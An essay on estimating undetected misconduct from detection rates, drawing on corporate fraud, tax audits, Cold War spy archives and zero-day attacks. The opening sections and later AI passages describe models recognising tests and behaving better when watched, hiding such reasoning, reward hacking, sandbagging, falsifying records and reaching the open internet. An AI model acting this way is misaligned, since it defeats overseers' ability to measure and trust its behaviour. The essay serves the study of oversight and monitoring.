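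In an audit, the target model may recognise the test, which makes misbehaviour look rarer than it is. The problem at airport checkpoints was different because the searchers recognised the tests, which made their measured detection rate too high.

Researchers can measure how well models recognise tests by asking them directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use, and asked which were which. They report the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, which would be 50% for guessing. The models' scores ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest model from each of three companies scored higher than that company's older ones. These scores are not the share of tests that a model recognises.

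Li and colleagues treat this score as an upper limit on test awareness, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The limit holds only if models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The score may also partly reflect writing style. In one experiment, all the models tended to judge conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, so a fair comparison requires real transcripts from the same model family.

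How often models mention a test in their visible reasoning gives a lower limit on how often they recognise one. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026), 11 of 15 models mentioned a test less than 5% of the time in every condition. The rate depends heavily on the kind of test. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI reports that its o3 model recognised tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in 2% of cases early in one stage of training and 20.6% later, while the rate on tests of ability stayed at zero.

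Some models recognise tests without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, for each of the six models it examined, a simple classifier could partly separate test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity. That doesn't show that the models use this information. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it.

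Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it mention tests less often, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave. Li and colleagues add that a model might behave worse in a test because it knows its actions have no real consequences.

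If a model does behave well in every test it recognises, and the tests it recognises are otherwise like the rest, then

rate in real use = observed rate / (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose a model misbehaves only when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, and an auditor sees it misbehave in 10 of 1,000 tests, or 1%. If the model recognised 80% of the tests, those 10 cases came from the other 200, which implies a rate of 5% in real use. If it recognised 98%, they came from only 20 tests, and the implied rate is 50%. If it recognised every test, the auditor would see no misbehaviour, whatever the rate in real use.

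The same problem affects a detection rate taken from an auditing game. None of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench stops when the model suspects a test, so the best tool's 58.0% success rate applies to models that misbehave whether or not they suspect one. If half of all deceptive models recognised the audit and behaved well throughout, d for the whole group would be at most 29%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

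More realistic tests help somewhat. The UK AI Security Institute made its simulated test environments realistic enough that models could not reliably tell real tasks from simulated copies. But when asked, the models could still recognise alignment tests, because the tasks themselves were unusual. Tests built from real conversations, like those in OpenAI's deployment simulation, avoid this problem but contain fewer opportunities for serious misbehaviour.

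A model whose reasoning mentions oversight less often may still have the underlying problem. In a scenario that gave o3 a chance to falsify records, its reasoning mentioned oversight or grading in 54.9% of cases at a late stage of training and 2.7% at release, while its rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says the model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or may have learned not to write such thoughts down, and that it is still working on a way to tell which.

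Auditors may be able to expose hidden behaviour by changing a model's internal activity so that it no longer treats the situation as a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. They could confirm that this worked because they had planted the difference themselves. Auditors would have no known answer to check against if a model had developed such behaviour naturally.

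## What does a sudden rise in scrutiny reveal about earlier misses?

Planted cases may be easier to find than real ones. Investigators can avoid this problem when closer inspection exposes real cases that ordinary checks had missed. To estimate the detection rate d this way, they need one group to come under much closer inspection for reasons unrelated to its conduct, while a similar group does not. If both groups had the same share of offenders beforehand, the difference in scrutiny explains the gap in the share caught afterwards.

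Let d be the detection rate under normal scrutiny and h the rate under close scrutiny. The share caught is prevalence × d in the ordinary group and prevalence × h in the other. Dividing the first by the second removes prevalence:

share caught under normal scrutiny / share caught under close scrutiny = d / h

The share of offenders caught under close scrutiny, h, cannot exceed 1, so the share caught under normal scrutiny, d, cannot exceed the percentage of firms caught under normal scrutiny divided by the percentage caught under close scrutiny. If inspectors catch 2% of firms under normal scrutiny and 5% under close scrutiny, d is at most 0.4 and at least 5% of firms are offenders. If close scrutiny misses a fifth of offenders, d is 0.32 and 6.25% of firms are offenders.

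### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

In 2001 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies. That autumn an accounting scandal broke at one of its clients, the energy company Enron, and it soon destroyed both firms. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to fear taking on another company that was hiding fraud. Journalists, investors and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for similar frauds.

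Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used this episode to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that began before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003, so the new scrutiny could not have deterred anyone from starting them. Their calculation uses the definition of conditional probability:

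Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) / Pr(caught given fraud)

This is C = N × d rearranged, using shares of all firms instead of counts. The share of firms that commit fraud and get caught comes from public records, and d comes from the Andersen comparison. The study used four measures of misconduct, based partly on actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market. The published totals and ratios imply the following counts.

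| Measure | Former Andersen clients caught | Other firms caught | Upper limit on d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Corrections to published accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| All securities fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC enforcement over accounting | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

Pooling all four measures gives a ratio of 0.38. Dyck and colleagues prefer to pool only the first two, which gives 0.33, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.45. A new auditor is likely to notice false accounts but could easily miss other kinds of securities fraud, such as a company's failure to tell shareholders that its profits depend on price-fixing.

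In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33, the estimated share of fraud that comes to light, gives the study's main result, that about 10% were committing fraud, whether or not it was ever detected (95% interval 7% to 14%). The same calculation implies that 41% misreported their accounts, though many of those errors may have been minor.

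The 10% figure relies on a detection rate of 0.33, but 168 of the 189 cases behind that rate are corrections to accounts, which need not involve fraud. If we use the rate for securities fraud, 0.47, the estimated prevalence is about 7%, and chance alone would allow anything from 4% to 13%. A 2014 draft of the study estimated that only a quarter of frauds were detected and that one large firm in seven was engaged in fraud. Both versions studied the same collapse, so their estimates differ because of the data and what they counted as fraud.

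Dyck and colleagues put the cost to shareholders at $254 billion a year in 2004 and $830 billion in 2021. They calculated the second figure by applying the old rates to a larger stock market, which assumes that fraud was as common as before, even though Congress had tightened the rules on company accounts in 2002. According to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, Dyck also speculated that the ratio of undetected to detected fraud is similar in Canada.

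### Were Andersen's clients more dishonest?

If Andersen's clients had committed three times as much fraud as other firms, we could learn nothing about hidden fraud from a ratio of one third. Dyck and colleagues therefore compared the two groups for the years 1998 to 2000.

| Measure, 1998–2000 | Andersen clients | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 1.9% | 2.0% |
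| Corrections to published accounts | 16.4% | 13.7% |
| All securities fraud | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| SEC enforcement over accounting | 3.5% | 4.6% |

Chance could explain all four differences. If the difference in corrections was real and meant that Andersen's clients misreported more, the upper limit on d for that measure would rise from 0.34 to about 0.40.

This comparison covers only misconduct that was caught. If a lax auditor's clients committed twice as much fraud but were half as likely to be exposed, the counts would look the same. Scores that estimate fraud risk from patterns in a company's accounts partly address this problem, because they can flag a firm that nobody has caught. On one such score, 32% of Andersen's clients exceeded the warning level, compared with 41% of other firms. Earlier research had found more earnings manipulation among clients of Andersen's office in Houston, where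 Enron was based, but Dyck and colleagues found no difference when they compared similar companies in Texas.

Andersen's clients also included more utilities and fewer banks than other auditors' clients, but excluding such industries hardly changed the results. Between 2004 and 2006, after the special attention had faded, misconduct came to light at similar rates in the two groups. That makes a lasting difference in honesty between them less likely. It also suggests that the scrutiny exposed some misconduct that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If it had only sped up detection, fewer cases would have been left to find at the former Andersen clients.

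### More discoveries or more allegations?

The study's point estimate assumes that the closer scrutiny exposed every fraud, which is unlikely. About a quarter of Andersen's clients kept their audit partner, who moved with them to the new firm. Enron also made auditors and regulators more alert at other companies, so the detection rate the study treated as normal was higher than usual. For both reasons, d, the detection rate in ordinary times, was lower than the ratio. If the closer scrutiny caught 70% of frauds, for example, d would be 0.23 and about 15% of large firms would have been committing securities fraud.

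False alarms would have the opposite effect and could make the upper limit invalid. A nervous new auditor may insist on correcting accounts that another auditor would have accepted. Share prices of Andersen's clients fell as its troubles emerged, and shareholders who have lost money are more likely to sue. The securities fraud cases are all allegations that companies settled out of court, so no judge ruled on whether anyone intended to deceive. Dyck and colleagues left out frivolous lawsuits and small settlements, but a company under suspicion might pay to end even a weak case.

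Suppose a third of the corrections at former Andersen clients reflected excessive caution of this kind. The number of real corrections would fall from 51 to 34, and the upper limit on d would rise from 0.34 to 0.51. If Andersen's clients had also misreported more beforehand, by the margin in the earlier data, the limit would be about 0.60. Experts could test for excessive caution by judging a sample of corrections from both groups without knowing who the auditor had been.

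SEC enforcement should be the measure least open to this objection, because the agency acts on relatively few cases and investigates them itself. It also gives the highest ratio, 0.52, as we would expect if some of the other allegations were unfounded. Dyck and colleagues suggest instead that the SEC had little to gain from pursuing cases linked to an auditor that no longer existed. With only 13 cases among former Andersen clients, the difference between 0.52 and 0.33 could also be due to chance. The evidence is therefore strong that ordinary scrutiny missed a large share of misconduct, but much weaker that it missed two thirds.

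### One equation for offending and one for getting caught

Sudden collapses are rare, but smaller differences in scrutiny are common. Some tax examiners are sharper than others, for example. The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a way to use such differences in *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990). The method has one equation for the chance that someone commits an offence and another for the chance that an inspector then detects it. The analyst fits both together, because a clean record can mean either of two things:

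Pr(nothing found) = Pr(no offence) + Pr(offence) × Pr(missed)

To separate the two equations, the analyst needs a variable that affects only one of them. Suppose a tax office randomly assigns returns to two examiners, who find evasion in the following shares of returns.

| | Employees | Self-employed people |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 8% | 24% |
| Examiner B | 4% | 12% |

Taxpayers did not know who would examine their returns, so the examiner cannot have affected their decision to evade. Examiner B must therefore detect half as much evasion as A. The difference between employees and self-employed people is harder to interpret, because self-employment can affect both evasion and detection. Self-employed people might evade three times as often, or they might evade six times as often and be half as likely to be caught when they do.

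Even the comparison of examiners gives only relative detection rates. If A finds everything, 24% of self-employed people evade tax, but if A finds only half, 48% do. To get a definite answer, the analyst must assume either that the best examiners miss nothing or that the two equations have a certain mathematical shape, such as one based on the bell curve. Former Andersen clients and other firms are like the two examiners' caseloads, and the estimate of 0.33 depends on the first assumption, that the closer scrutiny of former Andersen clients missed nothing.

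In *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (1991), Feinstein applied a version of the method to American tax audits from 1982 and 1985. This version allowed for an examiner finding only part of a person's evasion, whereas the earlier one had assumed that examiners find either all of it or none. In each year, 43 examiners had handled at least 15 of the cases, and Feinstein estimated a separate detection rate for each of them. Differences in detection explained at least as much of the variation in detected evasion as differences between taxpayers did.

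The average examiner found about half of the evasion. For every dollar found in 1985, the estimated total was $1.96, with a 90% interval from $1.47 to $2.45. Feinstein urged caution about these absolute rates because they are hard to identify from the data. The model also assumes that examiners never report evasion that did not happen.

*A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct* (Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou, 2014) uses records of SEC enforcement, which show only the product of two probabilities, that a firm cheats and that a cheating firm gets caught (d). Without further assumptions, the records rule out only values of d so low that more than 100% of firms would have to be cheating. Hahn and colleagues object to relying on the shape of the equations to separate the two probabilities, so they state their beliefs about d openly and check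 how much the estimated share of cheating firms changes when those beliefs do.

Because of this caution, Hahn and colleagues' method gave much less accurate estimates than a model that used the bell-curve equations in a simulation where those equations were exactly right. But researchers studying real fraud don't know whether the equations are right. According to Dyck and colleagues, a later version of this work estimated that 15% of firms engage in the kind of misconduct the SEC pursues, nearly twice the 8% that the Andersen comparison implies.

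### What random tax audits miss

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, audits a random sample of taxpayers to measure evasion. Random selection means that people who seem honest get audited too, but examiners can still miss what people hide. In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2021) studied 105,167 of these audits from 2006 to 2013. Examiners found that people had failed to report 4.0% of all income. The top 0.01% of earners looked the most honest, because examiners found that they had failed to report only 0.6% of theirs.

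The IRS's audits of people it suspects contradict its random audits. In 2010, the targeted audits covered about a tenth of the top 0.01% and found unpaid tax equal to 1.7% of everything the group owed. The random audits implied less than 0.1% for the whole group. That estimate is imprecise for so few people, but it should not be many times lower than what audits of a tenth of the group found.

The IRS corrects the results of its random audits with detection-controlled estimation. The correction raised the estimate of total unreported income from 4.0% to 14.0%, but for the highest reported incomes, the corrected estimate was still lower than the evasion the targeted audits had already found. Comparing examiners can reveal evasion that a strong examiner finds and a weak one misses, but not evasion that every examiner misses.

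In 2008 the US government began a crackdown on secret foreign accounts. It took legal action against foreign banks, which handed over customer records, and it later let account holders who came forward avoid criminal prosecution. A few hundred of the people who then declared an account had already been randomly audited. According to the 2021 study, examiners had noticed that the person had foreign assets to declare in only 7% of these audits, and in most of those they had concluded that the person was obeying the rules.

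The 2025 version of the study reports similar results for a narrower set of audits. Examiners flagged an undeclared account in fewer than 5 of 187 audits of people who later declared one for the first time, and in fewer than 5 of 98 audits of people who later joined the disclosure programme, so d was at most about 2% in the first group and 4% in the second.

These rates are somewhat too low, because anyone caught by an audit would have had to declare the account then and so would be missing from the later lists. To check how much this matters, Guyton and colleagues looked at all the random audits. The audits found secret accounts for a far smaller share of rich taxpayers than the share who later came forward, which was nearly 7% of the top 0.01%. A few of those who came forward may not have known the rules, though that is less likely for the very rich.

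Businesses that pass their income on to their owners, who then pay the tax, create a similar gap. When examiners audited individuals at random, they found only 4.6% of this income unreported, because they rarely examined the business itself. Random audits of one type of business in 2003 and 2004 found 19.5% unreported. If the two sets of audits were fully comparable, d for the individual audits would be at most 0.24.

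Even the business audits found little evasion, about 5%, at the largest firms with the richest owners. The IRS later made users of a suspect insurance scheme identify themselves, and participation was highest among those owners.

After allowing for foreign accounts and business income, the 2021 study estimated that the top 1% fail to report 21% of their true income, compared with about 7% for the bottom half. Six of those 21 percentage points were sophisticated evasion that random audits had missed. The 2025 version puts more weight on the uncertainty. The top 1% accounted for 11.4% of the unreported income in the random audits, and the corrections add between 9 and 33 percentage points to that share. Much of this range comes from assumptions about unobserved wealth. Income hidden abroad in 2007 could have been $29 billion or $165 billion, depending on how much money Americans kept there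 and what it earned.

Guyton and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model in which taxpayers can pay a fixed fee for better concealment. A shell company costs about the same whether it hides a thousand dollars or ten million, so mainly the rich find it worth buying. The IRS also audits the rich more often, which gives them another reason to pay. Checking a group more often can therefore push it towards methods that the checks do not detect, so d may fall even as inspectors work harder.

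The failure was in what the examiners looked at, and random selection remains useful. Reck, Risch and Zucman, who co-wrote the study, later restated the finding as one about random audits "as they exist currently".

### Shocks for influence operations, insiders and AI systems

A comparable shock for covert behaviour would have to increase scrutiny of one group for reasons unrelated to that group's conduct, leave a similar group under normal scrutiny, and expose behaviour that began before anyone could react. Most increases in scrutiny fail the first of these conditions. When a security service arrests a spy and reinvestigates the spy's colleagues, it has chosen a group that may be unusually easy to recruit from.

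A better test for insiders would closely resemble the Andersen case. Suppose a company that vets government employees goes bankrupt, and the government re-examines everyone the company had cleared but nobody its competitors had cleared. If this exposes offences at four times the usual rate, d is at most 0.25 for ordinary vetting. The government would have to count only offences that began before the bankruptcy, and confirm that the company had not vetted unusually risky jobs or done its work badly.

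A change of ownership at a social media platform would usually be a poor test. It affects every account at once, so no group stays under normal scrutiny, and operators can change their methods within days. The new owner may also define prohibited activity differently, which would change the count even if d stayed the same. To measure d, a new owner could store a copy of the data from before the sale, pick some countries at random, and have a new team search those countries thoroughly. Comparing the results with the old team's removals in the other countries would give an upper limit on the old detection rate.

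No published study appears to have used a sudden rise in scrutiny to estimate how many influence operations or spies went undetected. Researchers are better placed to make such estimates for AI systems, because developers can run a new monitoring tool on old logs. A model could not have adapted to a tool that did not exist when it acted. Developers can also run the old and new tools on the same sessions, so they don't have to assume that two groups behaved alike.

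The new tool will still make mistakes. *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) describes monitors tested on 10,919 AI agent transcripts. The best caught 80% to 90% of the runs that showed reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test) or sandbagging, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose a developer has 100,000 old sessions, 200 of them with real misbehaviour, and its old monitor caught 60. A new tool with a detection rate of d = 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of f = 5% would flag 170 real cases and 4,990 innocent ones.

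The developer has to review the 5,160 flags before estimating what share of cases the old monitor caught, because dividing 60 by all of them would give only about 1%. Dividing 60 by the 170 confirmed cases gives an upper limit of 35%, close to the true rate of 30%. The limit would be much less informative if both tools missed the same well-hidden cases.

Old logs may also lack information that the new tool needs. In the tests on the MALT transcripts, monitors needed access to the model's written reasoning to detect sandbagging well, but this access made little difference for detecting reward hacking. A developer that had stored only its models' final outputs could learn more about past reward hacking than about past sandbagging.

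Researchers who looked for patterns across many transcripts at once found nearly four times as many examples of reward hacking on CyBench, a set of hacking tasks for AI agents, as previous audits had. If both searches covered the same transcripts and the new examples are genuine, the earlier audits caught at most about a quarter of the reward hacking. Anthropic also suddenly increased scrutiny when it searched 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet. To estimate d from that search, we would need to know how many of those incidents the company's routine monitoring had already caught.

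## What have archives and later discoveries shown about past detection?

When a hostile government collapses, or codebreakers read its messages, investigators may get a list of its secret agents. They can then divide the number of agents they had caught at the time, C, by the number on the list, N, to find their actual detection rate, d. They can also check what they had believed about the agents they missed.

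German files from the First World War show that Germany sent at least 120 spies to Britain, according to the historian Christopher Andrew in *World War I*. MI5, the British security service, caught 65 of them, so d was at most 54%. But there is no convincing evidence that any of the others sent back significant intelligence. Some were on neutral ships and could report only what they saw in port, and others broke off contact with Germany. If the population is limited to spies who did real damage, d could have been close to 100%.

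### East German agents in West Germany

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, ran most of its spies in the West through a branch called the HV A. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi records, the HV A had about 1,550 agents in West Germany in 1989, and an estimated 6,000 West Germans and West Berliners worked for it over forty years. Herbstritt (2017) notes that these people volunteered and knew they were breaking the law.

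These figures give an upper limit on d. Nobody had stopped the 1,550 agents still at work in 1989, so West German services can have stopped at most 4,450 of the 6,000, or 74%. The true figure is surely much lower, because many of the 4,450 must have retired, lost access to secrets or died. (The limit would be too low if the West Germans had identified many of the active agents and were quietly watching them.)

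To calculate d itself, a historian would need to know how many of the 6,000 agents West German services had caught before the files became available. Using total convictions as C would overstate past detection, because after 1990 prosecutors used East German records to convict agents whom nobody had caught before.

The total is also uncertain because the HV A destroyed most of its files as the East German state fell apart. Historians rely heavily on Rosenholz, a set of microfilmed index cards that the CIA obtained and later shared with Germany. Müller-Enbergs (2005) reports that the films stop in December 1987, so they lack cards for at least 6,000 people of interest to the HV A. The match with the estimated 6,000 agents is a coincidence. Gedenkbibliothek's *Deutschland einig Spitzelland* (2011), an account of a talk by Müller-Enbergs, adds that names beginning with La, Le and Li are missing.

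The missing letters should hardly affect an estimate of d, since a spy's surname has little to do with the risk of capture. The missing years matter more, because agents recruited in 1988 and 1989 had little time to make a mistake. Few of them would have been caught, so leaving them out makes d too high.

The Rosenholz files also list many people who were not spies. The HV A kept a card for everyone who interested it, including West Germans whose passports border guards had copied so that Stasi couriers could travel under their names. Baltic Worlds describes the cards as a valuable aid in identifying possible agents, but not final proof. Counting every card as an agent would greatly overestimate N.

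### Soviet agents in the United States

In February 1943, the US Army began trying to decipher Soviet diplomatic cables to learn whether Stalin was seeking a separate peace with Germany. The project was later called Venona. The codebreakers produced their first readable messages in 1946 and found that many of the supposed diplomats were intelligence officers reporting on their spies. In *Venona*, Haynes and Klehr count 349 American citizens, immigrants and permanent residents with covert ties to Soviet intelligence in the deciphered cables.

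Even with the Soviet Union's own messages, American officials matched fewer than half of the 349 to real names, and nearly 200 remained known only by cover names. Ordinary detective work would have identified far fewer, because Venona led to most of the Soviet spies whom American counter-intelligence exposed between 1948 and the mid-1950s, only a handful of whom stood trial.

The detection rate for Soviet sources inside the atomic bomb project depends on whether we count those known to the public or to the FBI. When Julius Rosenberg went on trial in 1951, the public knew of two, Klaus Fuchs and David Greenglass. Three more appear in the cables: the physicist Theodore Hall and two people with the cover names Fogel and Quantum. The public therefore knew of two of the five, or 40%. The FBI knew of three because it had also identified Hall, but he admitted nothing under questioning and the government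 would not reveal the cables in court.

A sixth spy became publicly known in 2007, when Russia posthumously honoured George Koval, who had spied on atomic plants in Tennessee and Ohio. Counting him, the public had known of two of the six.

The codebreakers could read only a fraction of the Soviet traffic, so the 349 are an incomplete count. Defectors and confessed spies named other agents who do not appear in the deciphered cables. Elizabeth Bentley, a former Soviet spy, accused several dozen government officials. The cables corroborated her charges, which is good evidence that few of them were false.

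In principle, the share of Bentley's officials who appear in the cables would show what fraction of all Soviet agents the cables cover, as in capture-recapture, but cover names make that share hard to measure. An official whom Bentley named may also appear in the cables under a cover name that nobody has matched to a person, which would make the overlap too small and the estimated total too large. Leaving out the unmatched cover names could cause the opposite error, because the FBI could more easily identify people whom Bentley had already described. One person could also have several cover names, as when Fogel became Pers. The Wilson Center's *Vassiliev Notebooks and Venona Index Concordance* (2014), which indexes the cables together with notes from Soviet intelligence files, still gives no real identity for many of the names.

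The Venona cables, which the government released in 1995, show that some people had underestimated Soviet spying and others had exaggerated it. In 1945 and 1946, the White House met FBI reports of the spying with indifference and scepticism. By the 1980s, according to Haynes and Klehr, many commentators and perhaps most academic historians thought that it had been minor and had involved no high officials. But the cables show that one of the Soviet sources was Harry White, the second most powerful official at the Treasury. Senator Joseph McCarthy, on the other hand, wrongly claimed that the conspiracy reached Secretaries of State Dean Acheson and George Marshall. The cables support neither charge.

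### German agents in wartime Britain

During the Second World War, MI5 persuaded captured German spies to work as double agents and send Germany reports that the British had approved. J. C. Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the committee that supervised these reports. In *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, Masterman (1972) claims that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country" from the fall of France in 1940 until British armies returned there in 1944. He wrote the book in 1945 as a secret official history.

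At first, British officers assumed that Germany had several and perhaps many other agents in Britain, whose reports would expose any lies the double agents told. They had some evidence for this, since the Germans had told a double agent called Hittite to order late breakfasts at a London hotel until a German contact appeared. Masterman concluded that the other agents did not exist and that the British had missed chances to deceive the enemy by being too cautious.

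By July 1942, the officers had changed their minds. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 3)*, an independent researcher's study, reports that in that month the head of the double-agent section told a supervisory board that MI5 controlled every active German network in Britain. According to HistoryNet, the most convincing evidence was high-level German intelligence reports that the British had decoded.

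A spy in Britain might send reports by radio, in invisible ink or through a neutral embassy. The German officers who received them often relayed the information to Berlin by radio, and British codebreakers read many of those messages. The codebreakers could see that the double agents' reports were arriving and that Berlin believed them. They saw few competing reports that Berlin took as seriously, apart from those of an informant called Ostro and some others.

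Suppose each report from an unknown agent had only a one-in-five chance of appearing in a message the British could read. If these chances were independent, an agent who sent 20 reports would have about a 1% chance (0.8^20) of escaping notice. Skill at hiding in Britain would not have helped, because the information leaked at the German end. The British therefore did not have to assume that unknown agents were as easy to catch as known ones, an assumption that undermines most estimates of d.

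The method could still miss an agent who never got a message through. Jan Willem ter Braak, a Dutchman working for Germany, apparently landed by parachute around the start of November 1940 and lived in Cambridge. His body was found in an air-raid shelter on 1 April 1941. Masterman thinks ter Braak could not contact Germany and was perhaps the only parachute agent to escape capture. More than 25 agents landed in Britain that autumn, mostly by parachute or small boat. If ter Braak was the only one MI5 missed, d for these agents was at least 96%. Coldspur is less sure that he was silent, and notes that the surviving file suggests he probably transmitted until the batteries ran low.

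The Germans' choice of helpers for new spies was further evidence that few of their agents in Britain were free of British control. When new spies needed help, the Germans often gave them the name of someone already in Britain, who almost always turned out to be a double agent. If half of Germany's established agents had been free and the Germans had chosen helpers at random, the chance of ten helpers in a row all being double agents would have been about one in a thousand. The real evidence was weaker because German intelligence stations often knew little about one another's agents, so a separate network could have looked after its own people.

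The British also tested whether the Germans could recognise a double agent by deliberately running one, a Belgian seaman called Scruffy, badly enough for them to notice. They hoped this would make their other double agents look genuine by comparison. The Germans seemed unable to see it. A single test is weak evidence about d for the Germans, but the result fits Masterman's account of their methods, in which German officers defended the agents they had recruited against doubts from Berlin because their own prestige depended on them.

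After the war, the Allies checked German intelligence records for anything they had missed. Norman Holmes Pearson, an American who had worked in wartime counter-intelligence, wrote in the foreword to Masterman's book that the records contained nothing to shake British confidence. Coldspur is more doubtful. The authorised history of British wartime intelligence says only that the service listening for illicit radios discovered no uncontrolled agents, which is a weaker claim than saying there were none. Nobody has published a complete list of the agents caught and what became of them. The British also assumed that the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, sent all the spies, but the Sicherheitsdienst, the Nazi party's intelligence service, might have sent some too.

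The catalogue entry for The National Archives' *Government Code and Cypher School* records partly answers that last objection, because the deciphered messages include some from the Sicherheitsdienst. The best-known stories of spies whom MI5 missed also look unreliable. A book published in 1958 described a German agent, Hans Schmidt, who spied freely in Britain until 1945. Coldspur traces most of the story to Wulf Schmidt, a double agent whom MI5 had controlled since 1940. The claim that MI5 controlled German agents in Britain is therefore well supported for those who reported regularly, but much less so for any who stayed silent.

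German records also can't be treated as a complete and accurate list of agents. Andrew explains in *MI5 in World War II* that the double agent Garbo convinced the Germans he had 28 sub-agents, all of them imaginary. A historian who relied on the German files alone would add 28 people to N and conclude that MI5 had caught none of them.

MI5's success against Germany is weak evidence of how well it detected spies in general. In June 1940 it recruited Anthony Blunt, a Soviet agent who confessed in 1964, and he passed Moscow a huge amount of intelligence during the war. The officers who were right about German spies had no comparable access to Soviet communications, and only one of them is thought to have suspected Blunt.

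Soviet intelligence also misjudged Blunt. In 1943, it decided that the material from Blunt and four of its other British agents was too good to be genuine, and that the five were part of a British double-cross. It did not accept that they were genuine until a few months before the Normandy landings. German intelligence made the opposite mistake by trusting agents whom the British controlled. Both services judged their agents mainly by what they reported, whereas the British could check their own beliefs against German messages that they were secretly reading.

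### Computer attacks found in old data

Computer security researchers can look back in a similar way if someone has kept the data. A zero-day attack exploits a software flaw that is not yet public, so defenders do not know what to look for. Once the flaw is public, researchers can search old records for files that exploited it.

In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş searched records of the files that 11 million computers had downloaded. They took malicious files known to exploit particular flaws and checked whether any had appeared before the flaw became public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before they became public. Nobody had previously reported a zero-day attack for 11 of these, so defenders had noticed 7 of the 18. This gives a detection rate (d) of 39%, with a 95% interval from 20% to 61%.

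This is probably too high as an estimate for all zero-day attacks. The search could find an attack only if the flaw it used had since become public and security companies had since recognised its files as malicious. An attack using a flaw that is still secret would be missing from both C and N. A rare attack might also have reached none of the 11 million computers.

The attacks lasted 312 days on average, from the first sign of the malicious file to the publication of the flaw, and the longest lasted about two and a half years. Each attack may have begun earlier on a computer outside the study. The average also leaves out attacks that were still secret when the study ended, which likely include some of the longest.

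### Time to detection

Averages for spies have the same bias. Suppose 100 employees start spying in the same year, and each has the same constant risk of capture from then on. Ten years later, an analyst works out how long the captured ones had been spying. If *a* is the true average time to capture and T is the number of years since they started, the average among those caught so far is

a − T / (e^(T/a) − 1)

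| True average time to capture | Share caught within ten years | Average time among those caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 86% | 3.4 years |
| 10 years | 63% | 4.2 years |
| 20 years | 39% | 4.6 years |
| 100 years | 10% | 4.9 years |

The average time to capture among spies who are caught is always below five years, however well they hide. When captures are rare, they are spread almost evenly over the ten years, so the average is about half of that. An agency that catches spies after 4.6 years on average might be catching 39% of them within a decade, but with a slightly higher average it might be catching only 10%. The two averages are so close that chance variation would easily hide the difference between them.

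Medical researchers face a milder version of this problem when they study how long patients survive. If a patient is still alive after ten years, researchers can record the survival time as "more than ten years" and allow for it in the analysis. A security service cannot do the same for spies it does not know about.

Some famous American cases show how a late discovery can change estimates of how long spies go undetected. Aldrich Ames of the CIA spied for about 9 years before his arrest in 1994. Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, both arrested in 2001, had started about 16 and 22 years earlier, though Hanssen had stopped for long periods. Averaging these three cases in 2002 would have given about 16 years. In 2023, the FBI arrested Victor Manuel Rocha, a former ambassador who had begun working for Cuba around 1981. Adding his 42 years raises the average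 to about 22. In 2002, Rocha had already been an agent for longer than Ames or Montes had been when they were caught, but he was still undetected. These four are well known partly because they spied for so long, so their average does not apply to spies in general.

An adversary's files can correct the bias because they include agents who were never caught. If the HV A never had more than 1,550 agents in West Germany at once, its 6,000 agents had served for an average of at most about ten years by 1989 (1,550 × 40 / 6,000). That average includes agents who retired, agents who were still working and agents whom West German services arrested. However, it measures length of service rather than time to detection, which is undefined for an agent who quit after ten years without being caught.

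## Does a rise in detections mean more of the behaviour?

Most organisations can't wait for an adversary's files to open. They watch how their own counts change from year to year, and often take a rise as a sign that the behaviour is spreading. But C = N × d in every period, so the change in the count combines two changes:

C₂ / C₁ = (N₂ / N₁) × (d₂ / d₁)

The subscripts stand for the first and second periods. If a count doubles from 40 to 80, any of the following could have happened.

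| What happened | N | d | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 | 0.10 | 40 |
| Twice as many cases | 800 | 0.10 | 80 |
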